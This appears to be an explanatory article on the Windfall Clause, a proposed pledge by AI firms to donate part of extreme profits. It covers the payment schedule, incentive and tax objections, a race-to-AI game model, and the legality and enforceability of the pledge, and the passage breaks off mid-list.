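# The Windfall Clause: a proposed pledge by AI firms to give away part of extreme profits

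## What the Windfall Clause is and why it was proposed

The Windfall Clause is a proposed pledge under which a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) would donate part of its profits if they ever reached a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. Until then, it would owe little or nothing. Six researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the idea: Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe. They released a short paper in December 2019 for a 2020 conference on AI, ethics and society, and a full report in January 2020.

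The short paper *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) described an ex ante commitment by AI firms to donate "a significant amount of any ...". The commitment is ex ante because it takes effect before any single firm has a serious prospect of earning such profits. Donating means, roughly, giving the money to benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to the harm done by the AI that generated it. Extremely large profits, or windfall profits, are those a firm could not earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. AI of that kind is usually called transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

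In the full report, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) added a numerical threshold. Windfall profits begin when one firm's annual profits before income tax reach roughly 1% of gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. They found no firm in history that had earned that much. They set the threshold relative to the world economy because a sum that looks enormous today might look modest if AI made the economy several times larger. The threshold does not quite match the verbal definition, since a firm could in principle pass 1% of GWP by selling oil.

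A firm that agrees to the Clause is called a signatory. The other party to the contract is the distributor, the body that receives the money. The windfall function determines how much a signatory owes, at rates that rise with its profits much as income tax rates rise with income. Signing is voluntary, but the pledge is meant to be a contract that a court could enforce.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already used the name in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far exceed human intelligence. He used it to illustrate his common good principle, which holds that people should develop such machines only for the benefit of all humanity. In Bostrom's version, shareholders keep all profit up to a very high ceiling, for which he suggested a trillion dollars a year, and everything above that goes to humanity at large. O'Keefe's group replaced the fixed ceiling with one that moves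 with the world economy, and had firms give away a graduated share of the profit above it rather than all of it.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe recalled that people at the Oxford institute had liked Bostrom's idea for some time. They had not pursued it because they were unsure whether directors could legally promise to give away shareholders' money. O'Keefe studied that question as an intern in the summer of 2018 and concluded that they could. OpenAI, which might one day sign the Clause, helped fund the report, and O'Keefe was working there by the time of the interview.

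### The argument

The case for the Clause runs roughly like this:

1. AI may come to do most of the work by which people now earn a living.
2. The profits may pile up in a few firms.
3. Existing taxes and philanthropy would spread those profits badly, above all across borders.
4. Firms will agree to share more readily before anyone knows which of them will win.
5. So firms should promise now to share a windfall that most of them will never see.

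Earlier machines put people out of particular jobs, and new jobs turned up. Whether that happens again depends on how easily employers can replace human work with machine work, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. When replacement is hard, automation makes the remaining human work more valuable and wages rise, but when it is easy, employers switch to machines and the share of income paid in wages falls. AI that could do nearly everything would make replacement easy nearly everywhere, and O'Keefe and colleagues fear that many people would then be unemployable, however willing they were to retrain. Poorer countries would also lose the advantage of cheap factory labour, which has been a common route out of poverty.

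Profits could concentrate even if most people kept their jobs. Automation moves income from wages to the owners of capital, who are already few. Digital industries also favour large firms, because serving one more customer costs very little and the biggest firm can spread its fixed costs over the most customers. O'Keefe and colleagues add to these familiar points an argument about the generality of AI systems. If a system can apply what it learned from one kind of data to a different task, a firm gains by holding many kinds of data and running many lines of business. They acknowledge that economists are far from agreement on any of this. If skills transfer poorly between fields, each industry might end up with its own separate monopoly, and algorithms that need less data would weaken the advantage of the firms that hold the most.

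The main argument against relying on taxes is that governments spend mostly on their own citizens, and the firms most likely to earn a windfall are based in a few countries. People elsewhere would depend on charity or on their governments finding a way to tax foreign companies.

The argument about timing explains why the proposal asks firms to commit in advance. In the interview O'Keefe appealed to the "veil of ignorance", philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment about what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. O'Keefe suggested that someone who did not know whether they would be born in an early or a late industrialising country would have wanted the gains from the industrial revolution spread more evenly. AI firms in 2020 were in a somewhat similar position because they could not be sure who would profit most, although the leading firms already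 knew that they were leading. That uncertainty shrinks as the race goes on. "Every year that goes by, committing to this gets more expensive to firms," O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute. Early agreement also has a political advantage, because people bargain better in calm conditions than when some have become vastly richer and others resent it.

The case for the clause requires only a nontrivial chance of mass joblessness, just as a householder buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. In the short paper, O'Keefe and colleagues say that mass joblessness is neither inevitable nor, in their view, even probable. In a 2019 talk, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe warned against the Luddite fallacy, the repeatedly mistaken prediction that machines will end employment, and asked listeners to accept only that there were "plausible reasons to worry". The report's notes offer some support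 for that worry from a 2017 poll, in which 28% of the economists surveyed agreed that robots and AI would probably cause a substantial rise in long-term unemployment in rich countries if labour institutions and training stayed as they were.

But the Clause would help with unemployment only if a firm that had signed it made windfall profits. O'Keefe conceded in the interview that the gains might instead be spread over many firms, none of which reached the threshold, or go to a government or a university. Firms would then owe nothing under the Clause, even if AI destroyed just as many jobs.

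Any money the Clause raised would serve several aims. One is to support people who lose their jobs, by paying for retraining or for useful activities that have no market, such as community service. Another is to reduce inequality, on the grounds that a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one and that great wealth turns into political power, which the owners of a lasting monopoly might hold for a very long time. The Clause should also smooth the transition, because families with a financial cushion and countries with a stake in the outcome have less reason to take drastic action.

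The remaining aim is to influence norms, which the pledge could do before any firm made extreme profits. By 2020 many AI companies had published ethical principles, and critics had begun to dismiss these as "ethics washing". A binding pledge would give outsiders a specific commitment to hold a firm to.

### What a firm would get out of it

Because the pledge is voluntary and for-profit companies answer to shareholders, O'Keefe and colleagues offer firms three self-interested reasons to sign it. All three are standard explanations of why companies give to charity.

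The simplest reason for a firm to make the pledge is public goodwill. Some studies find that companies with a good record of social responsibility also do better financially, though the causation could run either way, since profitable companies have more to give. The pledge would earn goodwill only if customers believed the firm would keep it, and the report leaves open how to convince them.

Recruitment is the more specific reason. Skilled AI researchers were scarce and expensive, and employees at Google and Microsoft had shown that they cared what their employers did by protesting military and immigration contracts. The report cites a finding that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one.

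Nyborg and Zhang (2011), in *Is corporate social responsibility associated with lower wages?*, the working-paper version of the study, matched official wage records for about 109,000 full-time employees in Norway with surveys of students and young professionals. Respondents picked up to five employers they would most like to work for and ticked the qualities they associated with each. A firm's score was the share of those picking it who ticked social responsibility. The 38% is the estimated wage gap between firms scoring 1 and firms scoring 0, but no firm in the surveys scored above 0.88. The gap fell to 24% when Nyborg and Zhang allowed for differences between industries, and to 21% and then 18% with further controls. The 18% applied to men, while the gap for women was about 6%.

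The sample also included only popular employers, and the correlation does not show that reputation caused the lower pay. It is plausible that people accept somewhat lower pay to work for a firm with a good reputation. But the study measured firms' general reputation for social responsibility among Norwegian job-seekers, which is weak evidence of how much pay an AI researcher would give up for a pledge that may never require a payment.

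The last reason is political risk, the danger that governments or activists will turn against the company. A firm that had promised to share a windfall might face less pressure for harsh regulation, punitive taxes or seizure, and foreign governments that stood to benefit might object if its home state nationalised it. The report cites a loose precedent from the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made so much money from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

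This reason could both help and hurt the public. In the comments on *FHI Report*, an online summary of the proposal, a reader called Larks complained that it didn't make clear whether the Clause was meant to reduce taxes. O'Keefe answered that no private contract can stop a state from taxing, but that the Clause would probably make heavy taxation of a windfall less likely. If so, part of the firm's gain is tax that the public would otherwise have collected, and that lost tax must be subtracted from the donation to find the public's net gain.

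### Small cost, large benefit

All three reasons depend on signing being cheap. The relevant cost is the expected present cost, which is the future payment multiplied by the probability of having to make it, discounted for the years in between. This is small when the payment is distant and unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a donation is a transfer, so the public should gain about as much as the firm gives up, and should not gain a great deal if the firm gives up almost nothing.

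The report gives two replies. First, some of the benefits do not depend on any payment. People who know the Clause exists may worry less about AI, and the norm of developing it for the common good grows stronger. Second, shareholders discount distant costs steeply. At 10% a year, the rate the report uses for internet software firms, a dollar owed in forty years costs about two cents today. The public has no reason to discount the harm of a permanently unequal world in the same way, because that harm is about as bad whether it begins in twenty years or in forty.

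The reply about peace of mind seems weak. People would have to hear of the Clause, trust it, and be anxious about an event that its proponents call unlikely. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the hope that signing will be a "costly signal" of good character. O'Keefe said in the interview that it is cheap to promise 75% of a trillion dollars that one does not expect to have. The argument from discounting is stronger, but it deals only with time, and a low probability shrinks the public's expected gain exactly as much as the firm's expected cost.

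Bostrom had already pointed out that each firm's expected cost is small because each firm is unlikely to win, while the public collects from whichever firm does. If twenty signatories each have a 1% chance of being the sole winner, each firm risks little, but the public has a 20% chance of being paid. Inequality also matters here, because money that moves from rich shareholders to poor recipients can help the recipients far more than it hurts the shareholders.

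O'Keefe's group wrote that they were "not very confident" that firms ought to adopt the Clause, all things considered. They thought it promising enough to investigate further, and expected the public discussion to be worth having even if the Clause was rejected. The Future of Humanity Institute planned to continue that discussion with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an association of technology companies and civil-society groups.

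## How much a signatory would owe

The windfall function sets what a signatory pays each year. O'Keefe and colleagues offered one version as a "proof of concept" and thought the ideal function might look quite different. Their version measures a signatory's annual pre-tax profits as a share of that year's gross world product (GWP), divides that share into brackets, and applies a separate marginal rate to the profits in each bracket.

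| Profits as a share of GWP | Marginal rate | Share of all profits owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18.09% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 46.8% |

As a formula, with *p* for the firm's profits and *w* for its payment, both in per cent of GWP:

- *w* = 0, if *p* is at most 0.1
- *w* = 0.01 × (*p* − 0.1), if *p* is between 0.1 and 1
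- *w* = 0.009 + 0.2 × (*p* − 1), if *p* is between 1 and 10
- *w* = 1.809 + 0.5 × (*p* − 10), if *p* is above 10

The report's example is a signatory that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, more than Americans gave to charity in 2018.

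That is about 9.8% of the firm's profits, well below the 20% marginal rate. The average rate rises slowly because the lower brackets still apply to the first part of the profits. A firm earning 1% of GWP owes 0.9% of its profits, and a firm earning 2% owes 10.45%. A firm earning 10% of GWP still owes only 18.09%. To earn that much with a 20% profit margin, it would need sales equal to half of GWP.

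O'Keefe's group wanted the function to meet six criteria, three of which are explained here. The function is scale-sensitive because it measures profits against gross world product (GWP), so the thresholds rise as the world economy grows. It is transparent because anyone can calculate what a firm owes from the firm's accounts and a GWP estimate by an agreed body such as the World Bank. The 20% and 50% rates are meant to make it adequate, which means raising money in proportion to the problems the money is supposed to address.

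*The Windfall Clause* calls the 1% bracket a pre-windfall commitment. It roughly matches what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity, and it lets the signatory and the distributor practise while the sums are small.

Incentive alignment means that a signatory should always gain by earning more. Marginal rates achieve this because the firm keeps part of every extra dollar. If the 20% rate instead applied to all profits as soon as a firm passed 1% of GWP, one more dollar of profit in the 2060 example would raise the bill from $24 billion to $536 billion. The firm would then keep more money by holding its profits just below the threshold.

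The last criterion, competitiveness, is that signing should not leave a firm much weaker than rivals that have not signed. Firms with low profits would owe nothing under the Clause, and the 20% rate is slightly below the 21% federal tax on American companies. But a signatory would owe this on top of the federal tax, while a rival of the same size that had not signed would owe only the tax.

### What the definition catches and misses

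How much the Clause raises depends heavily on how profits are divided among firms. One firm with profits of 9% of gross world product (GWP) would owe about 1.6% of GWP. Ten firms with profits of 0.9% each would owe a total of 0.08%, a twentieth as much, on the same combined profits. The political power of one very large firm is a reason to ask it for more, but a twentyfold difference is hard to defend if the money is for people out of work.

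The gap also gives a very profitable signatory a reason to break itself up. Splitting into ten separate companies and giving shareholders stock in each might reduce the total owed, unless the contract also bound the successors. Moving profits between subsidiaries would not reduce it, because the Clause would count the group's consolidated profits.

A signatory that spends all its revenue on researchers' salaries and rented computing power reports no profit, so it may owe nothing for years, however dominant it becomes. If it builds its own data centres, it can still report a profit, because accountants deduct that cost over several years. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, well above its 2025 operating income of $129 billion, but that spending would not by itself wipe out the year's profit. A signatory in that position could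 owe money on profits it had already spent on buildings and chips.

Investment that pays off later only postpones the firm's payment, but the delay matters if people lose their jobs in the meantime. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a badly designed function might also tempt firms to hold profits down with unnecessary capital expenditure. Their own schedule has this fault to a small degree. At a 20% marginal rate, a wasted dollar reduces what the firm owes by 20 cents once it is deducted from profits, so it costs shareholders only 80 cents before tax.

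Some companies profit from AI that others develop. Nvidia designs the chips on which much of the industry runs. Fortune (2026) reported that data centres brought in $197.3 billion of Nvidia's $215.9 billion revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2026. An AI developer can lose money while its chip supplier earns a great deal, and if only developers had signed the Clause, it would not cover the supplier's profits. The report defines a firm as one that builds or uses AI systems capable of generating a windfall, or tries to, so it is unclear whether a company that only makes hardware would count. If such a company did sign, the schedule would count all of its profits, and nobody would need to work out which came from AI.

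Counting profits before tax means that tax and Clause payments together could exceed 100% of profits, as Larks pointed out in an addendum to *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023). US law normally limits a company's deduction for donations to 10% of its taxable income, and governments might raise corporate taxes sharply if AI made a few firms immensely rich. If a country taxed the top slice of profit at 60% and the Clause took 50% of the same slice, the firm would lose money by earning more.

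Larks suggested counting profits after tax instead. That would work, but any country that raised its corporate tax would then reduce the amount left for everyone else. The short paper by O'Keefe and colleagues mentions another remedy, excusing the firm from its Clause payments when the combined burden passes some reasonable limit.

### Where today's firms stand

According to the 2020 report, only one existing company had profits above the first threshold. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, made about $111 billion in 2018, or 0.129% of GWP. It would have owed roughly $250 million under the schedule. Apple came second with about $60 billion, below the $86 billion threshold.

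At least two technology companies have since crossed the threshold, which is $120 billion if world output is rounded to $120 trillion. Fortune reported that Nvidia's operating income was $130.4 billion for the year to January 2026, though this only approximates pre-tax profit because it leaves out investment gains and losses. Verdict reported that Alphabet's 2025 net income, which is after tax, was $132.2 billion, so its pre-tax profit must have been higher. On these figures, Nvidia would owe about $104 million and Alphabet at least $122 million, each around a tenth of one per cent of profits. A different estimate of world output would change these amounts, but both companies would stay above the threshold unless world output exceeded $130 trillion.

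The 1% threshold, where serious obligations begin, would be $1.2 trillion, about nine times what Nvidia earned that year. But Nvidia's profits are rising fast. It reported operating income of $53.8 billion for the following quarter. At that pace, it would earn about $215 billion in a full year and owe roughly $950 million under the schedule. OpenAI, which has spent more than it has earned, would owe nothing.

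### What signing costs today

O'Keefe and colleagues used the 2060 example to estimate the expected present cost of signing. They supposed that a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060 and would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. At a discount rate of 10% a year, this obligation would cost $64.9 billion today if it were certain, and $649 million given the 1% chance. The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million (in 2010 dollars), so signing would cost about 1.6 times as much.

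The calculation contains a slip. It multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas discounting at 10% means dividing by 1.1. Multiplying by 0.9 is equivalent to a rate of about 11.1%, and over four decades the difference adds up. The standard method gives, in billions of dollars:

488.12 × (1/1.1⁴¹ + 1/1.1⁴² + …) = 4,881.2 / 1.1⁴⁰ ≈ 107.9

A 1% chance of that obligation costs about $1.08 billion, or 2.6 times Gilead's donations. This correction and the other figures in this passage are recalculations and do not come from O'Keefe and colleagues.

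Even the higher figure, which covers the whole future cost of the Clause, looks modest beside a large company's giving. Gilead donated $414 million in a single year, and giving that much every year would have a present cost of about $4.1 billion. However, the estimate assumes that payments under the Clause stay level. If they grew by 3% a year along with the economy, the cost of signing would rise to about $1.5 billion.

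The estimate depends far more on the date and the probability. With the same annual payment, the expected present cost would be:

| First payment due in | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 41 years | $1.1 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 20 years | $8.0 billion | $79.8 billion |
| 10 years | $20.7 billion | $207 billion |

The cost doubles for roughly every seven years sooner that the windfall arrives. The world economy would be smaller in ten years than in 2060, so the payment would probably be smaller. But even half the payment would cost $10.4 billion if the windfall had a 1% chance of happening. A board that expects transformative AI within a decade therefore faces a much higher cost than the one in the report, and directors' legal freedom to sign depends partly on the cost being low.

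One variant in the report would set smaller obligations for firms with a better chance of a windfall, to even out the expected cost of signing. This might persuade the leading firms to sign, but it would also reduce the money the Clause could be expected to raise, because the firms most likely to pay would have the lowest rates.

### The effect on investment

A charge on profits may discourage the investment that produces them. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that windfall profits are too unlikely to add much to a firm's present value, and that even at the top rate the firm would keep half of each extra dollar. They also argued that in a windfall the gains would already be so large that sharing them would matter more than increasing them.

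Larks found this unpersuasive and put the objection to O'Keefe in an online exchange, using the example of a moderately risky project that returns 20% before tax. After corporate tax of about 25% and a Clause payment of 50%, only 5% is left, which is almost certainly less than investors require. The firm drops the project, and society loses whatever it would have produced. Larks argued that the objection holds even if other investments still go ahead, because the lost ones were worth having.

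Larks's example uses the 50% rate, which applies only above 10% of GWP. In the 20% bracket, the same project would return 11% and might still go ahead. If investors require 10%, a project needs a pre-tax return of 13.3% without the Clause, 18.2% in the 20% bracket and 40% in the 50% bracket. The 20% bracket would therefore still cause some loss, but less than Larks's example suggests.

These calculations also assume that a firm owes a share of its return under the Clause but cannot deduct the cost of the investment. If a firm can deduct its spending immediately, as with researchers' salaries, the spending lowers its Clause payment that year, which softens the effect for a firm already in the 20% bracket. A firm that invests now in the hope of a windfall later gets almost no such relief, because its current marginal rate is 1% or zero.

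The objection rests on a theorem in economics, the Chamley-Judd result. It holds that, in models where people save for a very distant future, the best long-run tax on income from capital is zero, because the tax's effect compounds. Savings that earn 10% a year grow about 45-fold in forty years, but only about 22-fold if a tax takes a fifth of the return each year, so a 20% tax removes more than half of what the saver would have had. People respond by saving less, firms have less capital to invest, and wages end up lower, so the tax can hurt even workers who own no shares. Larks concluded that redistribution should work through taxes on individuals' income or consumption.

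O'Keefe agreed that the Clause would discourage innovation to some extent. He said he was not an economist and had not known some of this literature, and he accepted that the report had not dealt with it adequately. He still thought the benefits probably outweighed this drawback. He added that individuals would be much harder to sign up than a handful of firms, and that executives and engineers might want to be first to build advanced AI whatever it paid.

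He also argued that AI capable of earning a windfall would probably bring serious dangers. A charge on the windfall would then work somewhat like a petrol tax that pays for roads, which tracks wear and tear imperfectly but well enough to be decent policy. Larks had already objected that high profits do not themselves harm others, and that a charge should fall on the particular harm, as a carbon tax does. O'Keefe agreed that such a charge would be better.

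A more promising defence is that much of a windfall might be economic rent, meaning profit beyond what was needed to attract the investment. Taking part of a rent does not deter investment. O'Keefe cited work by the economist Anton Korinek in favour of some taxes on capital, but admitted that it might not support the Clause, which applies the same rates to rents as to other profits.

### Paying in shares, and other variants

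Investors might also prefer firms that have not signed, since those firms can promise them more. This would perversely make it harder for the more public-spirited companies to raise money. The report proposes that signatories pay in shares instead of cash. For example, the distributor might hold contingent convertible bonds, which would turn into shares only if the firm made windfall profits. The firm could meanwhile raise money by selling new preferred shares with a stronger claim on those profits.

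Larks, who had worked as an equity analyst, thought the form of payment made almost no difference. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by issuing shares, and a company that has handed over $1 billion in shares can use cash to buy back the same number. Giving new investors a prior claim would not help much either, because priority matters when a company goes bankrupt, and a bankrupt company owes nothing under the Clause anyway. Investors care about how much of the profit they will receive if the company succeeds.

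Exempting new shares from the Clause altogether would protect new investors, but it would also let the firm escape its obligation. If a company with 80 shares signs and then issues 10 exempt ones, the top rate on its profits falls from 50% to 44.4%. A start-up that repeatedly sold exempt shares and paid its staff in them could reduce the covered shares to about 1% of the total and then buy them back.

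O'Keefe replied that later advice favoured issuing a special class of shares at signing and holding them in trust. These shares would have the lowest claim on the company and very little initial value. The arrangement would give the distributor a stake from the start, but money that goes to the trust still could not go to other investors. How much those investors mind depends on how likely windfall profits are. At the report's 1% chance in 2060, the cost is trivial for a large company, but venture capitalists count on the rare, enormous successes that the Clause would take money from.

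Basing payments on market value, which O'Keefe and colleagues called "especially promising", would deal better with a firm that reinvests everything, because its share price would reflect the profits investors expected later. Managers also could not push the price down without angering shareholders. But the firm might owe money in a year when it made no profit, and the market could fall after it paid, wiping out the wealth the payment was based on.

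Another variant caps the dividends each share can pay out and sends the excess to the distributor, much as OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns. A cap limits individual shareholders' fortunes more directly, but it fails the test of incentive alignment. Shareholders who have reached the cap gain nothing from further dividends, so they have little reason to want the company to earn more.

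## Whether firms would join and keep the pledge

A firm that signs the Clause alone commits to giving away part of any extreme profits without reducing its rivals' incentive to win. If all the firms sign, they may compete differently. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked when firms would gain enough from that change to want to join. They added the Clause to Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's 2016 model of the race to build transformative AI.

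### A race for a shared prize

Each firm in the model has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. Cutting safety therefore makes a firm more likely to win, but makes disaster more likely if it does.

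Three more quantities describe what the firms want and what they have promised:

- Enmity is how bad a firm thinks it is for a rival to win. It runs from 0, as good as winning itself, to 1, as bad as a disaster.
- The pledged share is the part of the prize that the winner gives away.
- Donation enmity is how bad a firm thinks it is for the prize to go to the Clause's good causes, on the same scale. At 0.2, the firm values a donated dollar at 80 cents.

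When firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A firm with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6 and so runs a 40% risk of disaster. A pledge makes losing less painful, because the loser also values some of what the donations achieve. The effect is the same as lowering enmity. With *t* for the pledged share and *d* for donation enmity:

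effective enmity = enmity × (1 − *t*) / (1 − *t* × *d*)

If firms pledge half the prize and donation enmity is 0.2, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28. That is less than the leader's advantage of 0.3, so the leader can maintain full safety.

The main example in the paper has two firms, a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 0.5. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk of disaster is about 23% without a pledge. If the firms pledge everything, they have nothing left to race for and the risk is zero. Both then expect to be better off if donation enmity is below about 0.42. With five firms, the same formulas give a 45% risk without a pledge, and the limit on donation enmity rises to 0.67. Bova and colleagues therefore conclude that firms have most reason to join when the race is most dangerous.

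But no one has proposed that firms pledge everything. The table below applies the model's formulas to smaller pledges in the two-firm case, with donation enmity of 0.2. A payoff of 1 means winning the whole prize safely. The figures are new calculations, and 18.09% is the share of profits that a firm earning 10% of gross world product would owe under the 2020 schedule.

| Pledged share | Risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
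|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 21% | 0.59 |
| 18.09% | 20% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 13% | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

A pledge of realistic size makes the race only slightly safer, and only if firms care what happens to the money. If a firm places no value on donations, *d* is 1 in the formula, and enmity stays the same however much the firm pledges. The firm then loses money without making the race safer.

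The model also assumes that every competitor joins. Bova and colleagues suggest an assurance contract, under which no firm owes anything until all have signed. This protects each firm from being bound alone, but it lets a single firm block the arrangement by refusing to sign.

The other large assumption is that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues argue that it usually would, because firms that learn where they stand in the race still tend to prefer the Clause to having none. But a leader far enough ahead to be safe anyway gains nothing from donating. In the two-firm case with a full pledge and donation enmity of 0.2, the leader would rather be free of the Clause whenever its lead exceeds 0.4. By the model's formulas, the leader would want to be free of it in 64% of races with two firms and 33% with five. Since the firm that has to pay would often want to get out, whether it pays depends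 heavily on whether the law would let it out.

### Whether directors may sign

O'Keefe and colleagues focused on Delaware law, under which many large American companies are incorporated. Directors of Delaware companies must act in the company's interest, but under the business judgment rule courts defer heavily to their decisions, even when the benefit to the company is intangible or uncertain. Donations must also be reasonable in size, and courts use the 10% limit on tax deductions as a guide. In the only Delaware case on this question, the court accepted a museum gift that the parties valued at between 7% and 17% of the company's net income.

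A payment under the Clause could exceed those figures. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the directors' decision by its expected cost when they signed, rather than by the eventual payment. They compare the Clause to stock options. In 2005, when Facebook was worth about $100 million, it gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a large block of options. He later exercised them for a gain of over $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but the grant was probably reasonable when Facebook made it.

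The Clause resembles executive stock options in cost, since both become expensive only if shareholders have become very rich. Their benefits are less alike, because options reward the executives responsible for the company's success, whereas signing the Clause brings a firm goodwill, easier recruitment and some political protection. A court would have to accept that directors could reasonably think these benefits worth the cost.

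The cost of signing has probably risen since 2020. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that signing would not breach directors' duties "unless windfall profits were imminent". A firm could still sign in 2026 by that test. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, cites a filing in which the AI company Anthropic reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year. A company making a loss is far below the $1.2 trillion threshold. But a 10% chance of a windfall within a decade would put the cost of signing at over $200 billion, which directors could hardly defend as an ordinary charitable gift.

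They might do better to argue that the obligation is proportionate. In the 2060 example, the signatory owes 9.8% of its pre-tax profits, or about 12% of what remains after federal tax at 21%. That share is within the range the Delaware court accepted for the museum gift, however likely the windfall becomes. But a single case about one gift is weak support for a permanent obligation, and a firm with still larger profits would owe a larger share.

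OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public mission as well as shareholders' interests. This makes the pledge easier for directors to justify, but they may still not want to sign it. Lévesque argues that when mission and money conflict, the leading AI companies end up choosing money, whatever their structure.

### Whether the promise would bind

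If the distributor promises something in return, such as publicising the firm's philanthropy, the Clause is an ordinary contract. If it promises nothing, American courts could still enforce the pledge through promissory estoppel, a doctrine that holds people to promises they should have expected others to rely on. Courts have traditionally applied this doctrine generously to charities. California and New York require that somebody actually relied on the promise, and O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up a distributor, or persuading another firm to sign, would be enough.

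Shareholders who sued years later, when the payments became large, would probably be too late. Delaware courts normally allow three years for a claim that directors breached their duties, and the period starts when the directors sign the pledge, even if shareholders don't know about it. Later payments do not restart the period. Shareholders who sued in 1990 over ships that the company Seaboard had chartered in 1986 argued that each year of the charter was a new wrong, but the court disagreed. For a pledge signed in 2026, the risk of such a suit would mostly be gone by the end of 2029.

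Even a shareholder who sued in time and won on the law might not stop the payments, because a court would also consider the harm to a distributor that had done nothing wrong. These obstacles to shareholder suits protect a signatory that wants to pay, but they would not hold a signatory to the pledge if it wanted to escape.

### Ways out

Moving profits to another company in the same group would achieve little if the parent company signs, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, because the Clause counts the whole group's profits. A firm might instead pay the money to shareholders as dividends before the distributor could collect it. But Delaware companies may pay dividends only from a surplus, which is calculated after subtracting their debts. Those debts would include what the firm owes under the Clause only if the pledge is legally binding.

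The firm might also sell its AI to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion, with $1 trillion going to shareholders and $2 trillion to the distributor. Shareholders would get less from a sale below $3 trillion than if the firm had kept the AI, while a sale above that price would benefit the distributor as well.

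That reply holds only if the firm sells at full value and records the proceeds. A law student who studied the Clause under English law in 2022 described a sale that meets neither condition. A large shareholder privately believes that one division has an 80% chance of producing a windfall, while everyone else doubts it. The shareholder gets the firm to sell the division cheaply to an outside company in exchange for that company's shares, then pass those shares on to its own shareholders. They now own part of any future windfall through a company that has not made the pledge.

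O'Keefe and colleagues accept that other loopholes probably remain. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that a firm would search for them on a scale no court had seen. A firm with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape a single year's obligation, while the people drafting the contract might have $10 million, a millionth as much. For comparison, Leike cited the "McLibel" case, in which two campaigners with about £30,000 lost to McDonald's, which reportedly spent several million dollars. Even there, McDonald's outspent its opponents by less than a thousand to one.

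One reply is that legal spending has diminishing returns. Once a side has excellent lawyers and all the evidence, the outcome depends more on the judge and the facts than on further spending. O'Keefe agreed, and added that the contract could require the firm to pay the distributor's legal costs. Leike's other example, the American states that sued the tobacco companies, supports this reply. The states ran up more than $8 billion in legal fees, largely because their lawyers worked for a share of the winnings. A distributor with a claim worth hundreds of billions could probably hire lawyers the same way. The imbalance seems most serious at the drafting stage, when the money is hypothetical and lawyers won't work for a share of it.

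O'Keefe and colleagues note that a firm that rich might go beyond hiring lawyers and bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court, but they don't claim that such measures would be enough if the rule of law broke down.

### When breaking the promise pays

The law student worried mainly about what a court could do after a breach. English courts normally award damages, which are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. They can compensate for a lost chance, but not if the chance was "remote speculation". If a firm breaks the Clause before it has made any windfall profits, the distributor has to persuade a judge that the firm was on course to earn 1% of the world's economic output, while the firm disputes this and holds most of the evidence.

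The court could instead order specific performance, which means making the firm do what it promised. English judges have discretion over this remedy and usually refuse it when money would be adequate compensation, as seems to be the case for a promise to pay money. They also refuse it when the promise was a pure gift, or when the order would force the firm to break a contract with an innocent third party, such as the buyer of its AI.

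A firm might find it cheaper to break the contract than to keep it, which economists call efficient breach. Suppose the firm expects to owe $100 billion. If it breaks the contract, it will spend $5 billion on legal costs and face a 50% chance of having to pay in full. Its expected cost is $55 billion, which is $45 billion less than it would owe, before counting the damage to its reputation. This danger is greatest before the windfall, because if a firm refuses to pay after it has earned the profits, the court has a definite sum to award.

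The student proposed several repairs, most of them with drawbacks:

- A panel of experts, chosen in advance, could set the damages. The firm would want sceptics about AI on the panel.
- The contract could state that both sides regard a windfall as more than remote speculation. A court might strike this out as a penalty.
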